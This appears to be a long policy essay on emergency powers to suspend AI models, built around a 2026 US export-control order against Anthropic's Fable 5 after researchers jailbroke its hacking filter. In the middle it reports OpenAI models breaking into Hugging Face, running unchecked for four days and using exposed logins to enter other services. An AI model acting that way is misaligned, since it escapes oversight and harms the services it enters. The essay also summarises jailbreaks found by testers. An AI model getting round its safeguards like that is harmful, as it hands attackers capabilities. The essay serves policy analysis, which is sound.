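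Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos give judges a larger role. In *Emergency Powers for Good*, they propose a test that courts could apply to emergency measures. Schmidt and Kimbrell objected in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that the test would excuse presidents who unlawfully abuse emergency powers for a good purpose. Chachko and Linos replied on Notice & Comment that their test would add to existing legal limits and would apply only to measures that courts actively review and that have clear sunset clauses. In AI cases, a good purpose would do little to help a court decide, because almost any official who withdraws a model will say that the purpose is safety, and may well believe it. The court would learn more by asking whether the danger was urgent and whether a narrower order would have been enough.

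### Breaking the law openly, or never suspending it

The legal scholar Oren Gross worried that when judges and officials stretch the law to fit a crisis, the stretched version remains available afterwards. He proposed that officials who believe they must break the law to protect the public should do it openly and admit it. The public, directly or through the legislature, could then approve the action or hold the officials to account. Not knowing which the public will choose should make officials hesitate.

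Applied to AI, Gross's approach would address a weakness of the June order, its disputed legal basis. An official who followed it would have announced that no statute covered the danger and asked Congress to ratify the order, rather than rely on a doubtful reading of export law. But people cannot sensibly approve or reject an action when the evidence for it is secret. A company might refuse to obey an order that the official has admitted is unlawful, and threatening penalties would then have little effect. Ackerman also objected that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may stir up fear so that they can keep breaking the law. Because new models come out every few months, open lawbreaking could become routine.

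The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that the same principles apply in an emergency as at any other time, though what they require changes with the circumstances. A health inspector who closes a kitchen before a hearing must still be honest with the owner, act no more harshly than the danger requires, and give the owner a hearing as soon as possible.

Lazar's approach gives officials in a hurry a more practical test, because they must justify each step they leave out. They may have time to describe the fault even when they have no time for a hearing. Describing a fault takes only minutes, so if the official who telephoned Anthropic on 12 June really gave no details, that needs a separate justification, such as protecting an intelligence source. The approach also suits a technology that has no clear boundary between normal times and emergencies. But a determined official can always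 claim that the circumstances required skipping a little more of the process, so the approach works better with a fixed deadline like Ackerman's.

### Emergency powers before any emergency

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the greater danger is that officials will act too early. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warned in October that growing fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency occurs. Frazier does not dismiss the risk, and titled an earlier op-ed *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*. But in another article, *Beware of panic policies*, Frazier urged lawmakers to resist the temptation to "move fast and ban things" when panic is highest.

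American history gives the warning some support. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes how President Trump declared a national emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said of the declaration, "I didn't need to do this." Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin wrote that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will", in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

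State governments are interested in such powers too. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). The plan would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Whether the plan bears out Frazier's warning depends on how the eventual law defines an emergency.

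A common reply is that governments need to prepare. TIME reported that a London think tank had warned that the British government lacks the powers to deal with an AI-enabled disaster. The think tank wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to models in an emergency. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, recommends that governments rapidly build the legal authorities, institutions and information channels they would need while avoiding overregulation in the short term. China's leaders have similar aims. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) quotes President Xi Jinping's call for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

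These proposals do not really address Frazier's objection to invoking emergency powers too soon. A person can share that worry and still want a legislature to define the powers in advance. A clear statute might even make officials less tempted to improvise with laws written for other products.

Recent incidents are a more direct challenge, because they suggest that emergencies have already begun. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, operated unchecked on the internet for four days, and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. Harm at that speed could easily occur before an ordinary administrative hearing is over. But officials cannot stop an incident that nobody has noticed, so the episode supports better monitoring at least as strongly as it supports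 skipping hearings.

Daniel Slate provides the strongest reply in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (2023). Slate observed that earlier theories justify drastic action only against a present or imminent threat, and rely on people approving the action after it has stopped a danger that everyone could see. A government that acts on a forecast and succeeds cannot show people what it prevented, because the disaster never happens. If officials must wait for a visible emergency, they can never legitimately prevent the first one. That might be tolerable for floods, which societies survive and learn from, but not for a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

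Slate's argument shows that visible harm cannot be the only acceptable trigger. It doesn't show that an official's forecast is enough, because if no disaster follows, either the action worked or the alarm was false. A government that acts on a forecast therefore needs evidence that others can check, such as a test that independent engineers can repeat or a danger threshold that it published beforehand.

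Ackerman insisted on an actual attack as the trigger partly because security services always describe threats as serious, and their secrecy keeps outsiders from assessing their reports. But he was mainly concerned with a power to detain people on suspicion. For epidemics and natural disasters, where acting quickly limits the damage, he accepted emergency powers to seize property and impose quarantine. He thought the victims of such measures were unlikely to be treated as political enemies.

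Suspending a commercial model is more like a quarantine than a detention, which is a reason to allow it on weaker evidence. The comparison is less reassuring when officials already see the developer as an opponent. Some officials had expressed hostility towards Anthropic by June, so the government needed better evidence against it than against a company with which it had no quarrel.

### A model of when to act first

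A simple calculation can help to show when waiting for a hearing costs more than acting at once. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- *p*, the chance that the threat is real, is 0.2.
- *h*, the harm per hour if the threat is real and the model stays available, is $10 million.
- *C*, the cost of a shutdown per hour, is $1 million.
- *K*, the one-off cost of an order that turns out to be wrongful, is $40 million. It might include customers who leave for good.
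- *T* is the number of hours that a hearing takes.

Assume that the hearing reveals the truth and that a shutdown stops all the harm. If officials wait, the expected cost is *p·h·T*, or $2 million for every hour of the hearing. If they act first, they pay *C·T* for the shutdown and risk paying *K* if the threat is not real, for an expected cost of *C·T* + (1 − *p*)·*K*. That comes to $1 million an hour plus $32 million. After the hearing, the costs are the same either way. Officials should therefore act first only when

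(*p·h* − *C*)·*T* > (1 − *p*)·*K*.

With these numbers, the left side grows by $1 million an hour and the right side is $32 million, so the threshold is 32 hours. A government that can hold a hearing in a day should hold it before acting, because waiting costs $48 million and acting first costs $56 million. If the hearing takes a week, the government should act first, because waiting costs $336 million and acting first costs $200 million.

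A procedure's slowness can thus justify skipping it. Cutting the hearing from a week to a day reduces the expected cost of the better choice from $200 million to $48 million. An official who claims urgency should have to explain why a faster hearing was impossible. A government that acts first still has reason to hold the hearing quickly, since an unnecessary shutdown costs $1 million an hour.

*T* is the time it takes to find out the truth, which may be much longer than a meeting. The government can fairly point out that the June order ended only after 18 days and an evaluation by BIS. If officials could not have resolved the question sooner, these numbers make acting first the better choice under the formula.

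But officials can often choose something between a full shutdown and doing nothing. Suppose a narrower order, such as blocking certain hacking requests, prevents 80% of the harm at a quarter of the hourly and one-off costs. If the hearing takes one day, the expected cost falls to about $24 million, half the cost of waiting. The narrow order is then worth imposing immediately, although the full shutdown is not.

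The threshold depends heavily on *p*. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Chance that the threat is real | Act first if the hearing takes longer than |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 15% | 68 hours |
| 20% | 32 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours |
| 30% | 14 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours |

The value of *h* should include only harm that the order would prevent, so it is much smaller if rival models that stay on sale can do the same things, as Anthropic argued in June. But giving notice can raise *h* if it prompts attackers to exploit a fault while they still can.

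The calculation becomes unreliable when a small chance of an enormous loss dominates it. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in irreversible damage during the hearing would add $1 billion to the expected cost of waiting, far more than everything else combined. Some people would accept that result. *Radical Optionality* describes the precautionary principle as the idea that governments should act decisively against potentially catastrophic risks even without complete scientific certainty.

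If a tiny chance of catastrophe were enough to justify a shutdown without a hearing, it would justify shutting down every new model that way, because nobody can measure a chance that small or rule it out. A shutdown might also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for example if defenders lose the tool they were using to repair critical software. Officials who rely on an extreme risk should be able to describe how the harm would happen and why it might happen within the next few hours or days. Otherwise, the result of their calculation depends mostly on which tiny probability they chose.

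Officials also do not bear *C* or *K*, so they have little reason to count them in full. Ackerman wanted the state to compensate innocent people detained in an emergency, and noted that Canada's Emergencies Act requires compensation for people injured by emergency measures. A similar rule for developers would make wrongful orders expensive for the government. It might also make officials too reluctant to act on a real threat, because the budget would show the payments for false alarms but not the attacks prevented.

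The estimate of *p* may also be biased. Ackerman observed that security services have no incentive to be optimistic. A developer with a new product on sale has an incentive to understate the danger. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 15%, but anxious officials put it at 30%. They will act before a hearing if it would take more than 14 hours, even though they should be willing to wait up to 68. If the hearing would take a day, their mistake has an expected cost of $22 million. If the company's engineers instead persuade them that the probability is 10%, they will wait for the hearing however long it takes.

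## Choosing who judges the technical danger

The case for acting before a hearing depends on how likely the threat is to be real, and someone has to estimate that. In June, that meant finding out what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, whether rival models would have provided it too, and how close a wider bypass was. Every institution that might have answered these questions had a serious weakness.

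### Comparing imperfect institutions

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard law professors, argued in *The Legal Process* (1958) that each kind of institution suits particular kinds of decision. Courts are good at applying principles to a dispute between two parties, legislatures at weighing the interests of many groups, and agencies at building specialist knowledge. A lawyer should therefore ask who ought to decide a question as well as what the right answer is.

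Neil Komesar warned in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that people often notice one institution is bad at something and conclude that another should do it, without checking whether the other is any better. He thought institutions tend to get worse together, because the same complexity makes the work harder for all of them. With AI, the secrecy and technical difficulty that make the Commerce Department a doubtful judge of a language model also hamper courts and Congress.

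Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made a similar complaint in 2003 about theories of how judges should read statutes. The theorists assumed an excellent judge, although real judges are short of time and information. A method that suits a brilliant judge may produce worse results than a cruder rule when ordinary judges use it. Likewise, a department with few AI engineers might do better with a simple published threshold than with broad discretion, even if the threshold is sometimes wrong.

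If the government does nothing, the developer decides for itself whether the model stays available. A critic who says officials should have stayed out of the June order because they lacked expertise therefore also has to argue that Anthropic, or some other body, would have judged the danger better.

### The candidates

The table compares nine possible judges of a reported weakness in a model.

| Body | Expertise in AI models | Access to the model | Speed | Independence | Use of secret evidence | Accountability |
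|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Low; its strength is exports | Through the developer or other agencies | Hours to issue a letter | Under the commerce secretary | Yes | Congress and, to a limited extent, courts |
| CAISI | High, but few staff | By agreement with developers | Days to weeks | Weaker since it moved closer to the White House | Yes, with other agencies | Congress, though it has stopped publishing |
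| NSA | High on hacking | Yes, for Mythos | Hours to days | From developers, but not from the president | Yes | Closed congressional committees |
| White House | Low | Through agencies | Hours | Openly political | Yes | Voters and Congress |
| Congress | Low | By request or subpoena | Months | From the president, but partisan | Some members | Voters |
| Courts | Low | Through evidence from the parties | Days for a temporary order, otherwise months | High | Yes, in closed session | Published reasons and appeals |
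| Outside evaluators | High | Only what the developer allows | Days to weeks | Depends on who pays them | Rarely | Mainly their reputation |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | By agreement with developers | Hours to weeks | From US politics | Only what Washington shares | British ministers and Parliament |
| The developer | Highest | Complete | Hours | None, since it sells the model | Only what officials share | Shareholders, customers and courts |

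BIS is by far the larger of the two Commerce bodies, with several hundred staff and a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025. Most of its work concerns goods, who buys them and how the buyers use them. That experience is useful for judging whether a foreign military could obtain a model, but much less useful for judging whether a jailbreak is serious.

CAISI has the more relevant expertise but very little money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its main tasks come from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which it evaluates American and foreign models for national security risks. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put its working budget at about $15 million, including a loan from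 a government technology fund. The think tank estimated that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year, and that doing everything in the plan would take $84 million. At the think tank's figure of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power.

More money may be coming, though less than those estimates suggest is necessary. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. In late June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year until 2032, less than the administration had requested. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, as Roll Call's *Federal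 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A larger budget would not solve every staffing problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* noted that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April, officials hired and fired one director within days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The White House explained the plan by saying it had had problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters,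 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

People disagree about whether the move helps. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported fears that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry, and hopes that closeness to the president would bring it prominence and money. Both could happen, because a tester who works beside the decision-makers is more likely to be present when they decide but will find it harder to tell them they are wrong.

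The NSA has more resources, although its budget and staff numbers are classified. Its staff look for software flaws professionally and can compare test results with intelligence about what foreign hackers are doing. On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that told the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers.

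That arrangement makes the results hard for outsiders to check. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd raised reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The news story he cited appeared on 9 June, so the reported instruction came before the order against Anthropic. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish where possible.

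The federal government also had gaps in its access to models. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its April release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that in January 2025 Trump cancelled President Biden's main order on AI, which included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' own safety tests. Without such a scheme, officials depend on agreements with developers and on tips from companies like Amazon.

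The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to a well-funded version of CAISI, with an annual budget about eight times as large. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it. But the institute answers to British ministers. American officials could use its tests as evidence, but they could not ask Congress or voters to accept a shutdown simply because a foreign agency recommended it.

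Congress and the courts are poorly placed to make the first assessment of technical danger. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and judges often defer to the executive on technical predictions about national security. Both are better at checking afterwards whether someone competent examined the evidence. For example, a judge can check whether anyone tested the rival models, even without understanding how a classifier works.

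### Who judged the weakness in June 2026

Amazon's researchers did the original testing. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had asked them to. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the restrictions, told Hendrix (2026) in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that Amazon would normally test Anthropic's models because it runs them on its own computers and shares responsibility for their security.

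Digital Today reported that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. About six senior officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took part in three calls. Bessent told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision." Trump then approved the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

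Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) pointed out that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Herrera and Nolan explained that he led the response to Mythos largely because attacks using it could threaten the financial system. That made it sensible for him to weigh the consequences of an attack, but it gave him no special ability to judge how likely one was.

The NSA's review is the best evidence that officials made a competent technical judgement. It is compatible with Kessler's testimony that other agencies had not reviewed the controls, because checking Amazon's findings is a different task from checking the order. But if the NSA confirmed only that the bypass worked, it settled something that Anthropic had not denied. Determining whether the bypass gave attackers anything new was harder, and required trying the same requests on other models. Anthropic has described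 doing this, but the government has published no such comparison.

Katie Moussouris, the security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, gave the most detailed public description of the tests. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers used publicly catalogued flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws, and found no new vulnerabilities in real software. This supports Anthropic's statement that the flaws were already known, but it doesn't show that the technique could find only known flaws. Researchers often test a technique on known flaws so that they can check the results.

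Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write code demonstrating them. Stamos distinguished this from Mythos's unusual ability to search an enormous program for hours, find many flaws and turn them into a complete working attack. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that. Stamos also said that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 would do what Amazon asked without a jailbreak, because they had no comparable filter.

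Stamos accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, and said the available security tests "are not fantastic". He was less careful about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that day. He guaranteed that it could do everything the government had punished Fable for, but this was an informed expectation, since he acknowledged that nobody had yet published tests of its hacking abilities.

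The available test results were limited. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a simulated multi-step attack in which the UK institute gave each model ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had released in April, succeeded three times. A difference of one success could easily be chance, so the result gives little support to the official who told Axios that Mythos had set a bar that other models did not surpass, though it doesn't prove that the models were equal. The government may have had better evidence from its classified tests.

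The UK institute had also tested Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation of the model, reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. If that jailbreak still worked when Anthropic released the model, a competent government tester had already found something comparable to Amazon's discovery, and officials should have been able to ask about it before the launch. If Anthropic had fixed it by then, Amazon's bypass was a second failure, which makes officials' worry about further failures more reasonable.

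The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the argument about Fable missed the larger trend. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves*, he called the model "another incremental improvement" and assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. A ban could therefore delay the problem only briefly, but at least one official wanted that delay to give the government time to strengthen its own systems. Schneier and that official could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether a few months' delay justified a ban.

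Much of the expert protest was also about the harm from the shutdown. Moussouris said that professionals would stake their reputations on the belief that, "whatever the paper says, it is not worth kneecapping our defenses". Because this belief does not depend on the paper's findings, it is a view about policy, and the number of specialists who share it is weak evidence of how dangerous the bypass was. It is some evidence of the harm from the shutdown, which security professionals are well qualified to judge.

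### What standard a developer had to meet

Stamos compared the order with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounding a Boeing aircraft. The FAA has detailed written rules and keeps staff in Boeing's factories. When it grounds a plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Stamos believed Anthropic knew neither, and he called the result "vibes-based regulation". The comparison is a little unfair to officials facing a new technology, because the FAA has had decades to write its rules. The criticism is fairer when applied to the days after the order, because officials then had time to write down what they wanted.

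Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the charge more strongly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026. He wrote that the executive order of 2 June had in practice created a compulsory licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. Even the administration, he wrote, "does not seem to know" what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

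Ball's move to OpenAI, which he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, became public around the same time. His defence of Anthropic might be more credible because OpenAI competes with it. But the government had also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Ball's new employer would benefit from clearer and looser rules. What officials said is a better test of his charge.

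Officials had only partial answers, namely the Mythos bar and Kessler's later talk of a step towards objective standards. The bar sets which models need review, but not what a model must do to pass. Officials also wanted the government's systems hardened first, which was outside Anthropic's control.

Every model has some jailbreak, and officials have not said which ones a developer may leave unrepaired. The government could reply that it did give Anthropic a standard on the day, which was to fix the reported bypass, and David Sacks says that would have been enough. That standard is clear and reasonable for one fault, but it doesn't help the next developer decide which jailbreaks to fix.

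Some officials were judging the company as much as the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". There is a good argument for judging the company, because a regulator who cannot test everything has to rely on developers to take warnings seriously. A developer that dismisses a warning gives officials reason to doubt its other assurances. But an arrogant company can still be technically right, and officials who punish the attitude without settling the technical point encourage developers to sound worried rather than to make good assessments.

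### Two ways of being wrong

Anyone who judges a model can mistakenly stop a safe one or leave a dangerous one available, and the second mistake is easier to see. If officials leave a model on sale and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, everyone will ask why the officials did nothing. If they withdraw a safe model, software flaws it would have found stay unrepaired, and nobody can say which later attacks a repair would have prevented. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, wrote that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Few voters would have blamed an official for those flaws if the model had never been available.

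Economists have long argued that drug regulators have a reason to ask for more evidence than patients' interests require. An official who approves a harmful medicine faces public hearings, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that earlier approval would have saved them.

An agency and a developer can agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous and still disagree about stopping it. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *a* the harm from stopping a safe model, and *b* the harm from leaving a dangerous one available. Stopping the model is the better choice when *p·b* > (1 − *p*)·*a*, or when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Now suppose the harms are equal but the agency counts all of *b* and only a tenth of *a*, because few people notice the safe models it stops. It will act whenever *p* is above about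 9%. A developer that counts all of *a* and only a tenth of *b* will keep selling until *p* reaches about 91%. If both put the chance at 30%, the agency will want a shutdown and the developer will refuse, even if both are honest and competent.

The bodies in the table have different incentives. The NSA will be blamed if an attack succeeds, but will face much less criticism if a useful model is kept off the market. CAISI may have a reason to go easy on American models. Gates and Szakal's budget presentation says that the centre's extra money is meant to speed up American innovation and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as well as to pay for testing. White House officials face pressure in both directions, since the president has promised American leadership in AI and would also have to answer for a disaster.

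Institutions can reduce the imbalance by holding each side accountable for the kind of mistake it tends to neglect. For example, an agency could publish how many of its orders proved unnecessary, with an estimate of what each cost. The law could make a developer pay for damage done with its model if the developer had ignored a specific warning.

### Restraint, delegation or more capacity

If a government cannot judge a model well, it could hold back, hand the technical question to someone else, or build up its own expertise before using its powers. Holding back avoids the risk that an order based on a bad assessment does a lot of harm, but it leaves the decision with the developer. Weak evidence is a better reason to issue a narrow, temporary order, such as one to block the reported technique, than to issue none.

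Delegation can quickly improve the evidence, especially if the second evaluator works independently of the first. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 reported jailbreaks are dangerous, and that an evaluator correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 dangerous jailbreaks and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be false. If a second evaluator of the same quality checks those 140 cases and makes its mistakes independently, about 50 will remain flagged, and roughly four in five of those will be dangerous. However, the two evaluators together will miss about 10 dangerous jailbreaks instead of 5. Two agencies that read the same Amazon report without repeating the tests would gain much less, because they would share its mistakes.

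CNAS proposed a permanent process, run by CAISI and the NSA, that would do this kind of checking. Staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and rate it on four points:

- how many kinds of request it works for;
- whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long autonomous tasks;
- how dangerous the results are, compared with what people can already get elsewhere;
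- how many people have the technique or could reproduce it.

The response would depend on the rating, and could range from repairing the fault to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first point and probably on the last, since few people appear to have had the method. The dispute centred on the third point, and officials would have learned more about it from a test on GPT-5.5 than from another call with Amodei. Such a test need not take long, since a team that can discover a new universal jailbreak in six hours can probably repeat a documented narrow one in less time.

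An elected government, rather than the evaluators, should decide how much risk the public must accept, because voters can hold it accountable in a way they can't hold a laboratory. For example, it is a political choice whether to take a product away from millions of people to give defenders a few months' head start. Delegation works best when evaluators report what a model can do, how sure they are, and what rival models can do, and officials then use that information to make a decision and defend it.

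Building capacity first is the best long-term answer, but in an emergency, a government that waited for a fully staffed CAISI would have to ignore real dangers for a year or more. The argument is stronger as a criticism of officials who knew about the shortage and did nothing. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Five months later, the administration had to judge Fable 5 in a day. Some remedies do not need a new budget. The Institute for Progress suggested that other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff under existing law. BIS could start by doing this, since it already has the power to restrict a model and CAISI has the people who know how to test one.

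## Finding a law that permits the order

Officials who have judged a danger correctly still need a legal power to act on it. An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 only if a statute covered what he was restricting. He chose export control law. The main alternatives were the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the government's freedom to choose its suppliers.

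### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", as well as "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

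The Act also expressly allows "is informed" letters to individual companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing public restrictions. Those letters raised fewer legal doubts because chips physically cross a border.

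A company has few legal ways to challenge such a letter. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". Courts can generally still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute. A company therefore has a better chance arguing that BIS had no power over its product than arguing that BIS misjudged the risk.

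### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Suppose a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. A computer in the United States runs the model and sends back an answer. Lutnick's order treated this as an export. Whether it was an export depends on what left the country. Rozenshtein separates three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs and mere access to it.

**Weights** are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, so sending them to Toronto would be much like sending any other controlled technology. But the paralegal never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, and Rozenshtein warned that it might lock out some of the people needed to fix the fault. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put weights on the list of controlled items,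 but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. BIS can still use an "is informed" letter for items that are not on the list.

**Outputs.** If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might itself count as technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* rule, a written exchange of technology with a foreign person is a release, and a chatbot's answer appears to qualify. The rules already cover some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions that protect people who report software flaws. This is the government's best legal basis for addressing the danger it described. But it supports controlling only certain answers, and would not cover work unrelated to hacking, such as the paralegal's contract. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no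 controlled item that their answers would help to make. Mayer Brown also noted that the regulations define technology as "required" information, while the statute uses the word "necessary".

The order covered all foreign access, which is the hardest position to defend. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BSA (2023), a software industry group, quoted that opinion when BIS was considering limits on remote access to AI chips. BIS (2014) considered a case closer to this one, in which customers used all of a program's features online without downloading it. Mayer Brown reported that BIS had consistently treated such access as outside its rules, and that the opinions were still on the BIS website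 in June.

The government can argue that those opinions don't apply to Fable 5, because an ordinary online program usually returns a processed version of what the customer put in, while Fable 5 may give the customer knowledge they did not have. BIS can also change how it interprets its own rules. But a company that relied on 17 years of advice could reasonably complain if the change came in a private letter with immediate effect.

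Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises a 2011 BIS opinion that a foreign employee who maintains a cloud provider's servers does not receive an export of customers' files by doing so. The same employee might need a licence to see other controlled technology on those servers. By that reasoning, the order had a firmer basis for covering Anthropic's engineers who handle weights than for covering its customers.

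The government might also argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing it over, if enough access can be used to reproduce it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison from the rules on software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, while computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export* rule counts giving source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to the other. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The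 comparison is limited because the exception for object code applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending a program abroad can still be an export, whether as source code or object code, but Anthropic's foreign customers did not receive the program in either form.

The essay suggests that Anthropic could also defend itself by citing the regulations' exemption for software that is already widely available. The public could use Fable 5 but could not download it. If access isn't the same as receiving the model, Anthropic had neither exported nor published Fable 5. If access is the same, Anthropic had exported it, but the government has to explain why a model open to the general public was not already published. The government could answer that customers had to accept Anthropic's terms, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

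Congress was considering this question when Lutnick acted. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that BIS needed more authority. It is some evidence of that, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about powers an agency already has. Courts are also wary of using a later bill to interpret an older statute.

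Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, made a practical case for the government. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act before the facts are certain, but it doesn't help with the legal question because it assumes there was an export to stop.

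Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the text of the order. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The uncertainty is greatest for ordinary customers. A narrower order limited to weights and specified hacking outputs would have been much easier to defend, though Anthropic would have had to enforce it with the same kind of safeguards that officials no longer trusted.

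### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, including by sending interim letters to particular companies. An export control expert told Reuters, in the report carried by the Miami Herald, that the department had never used this power before.

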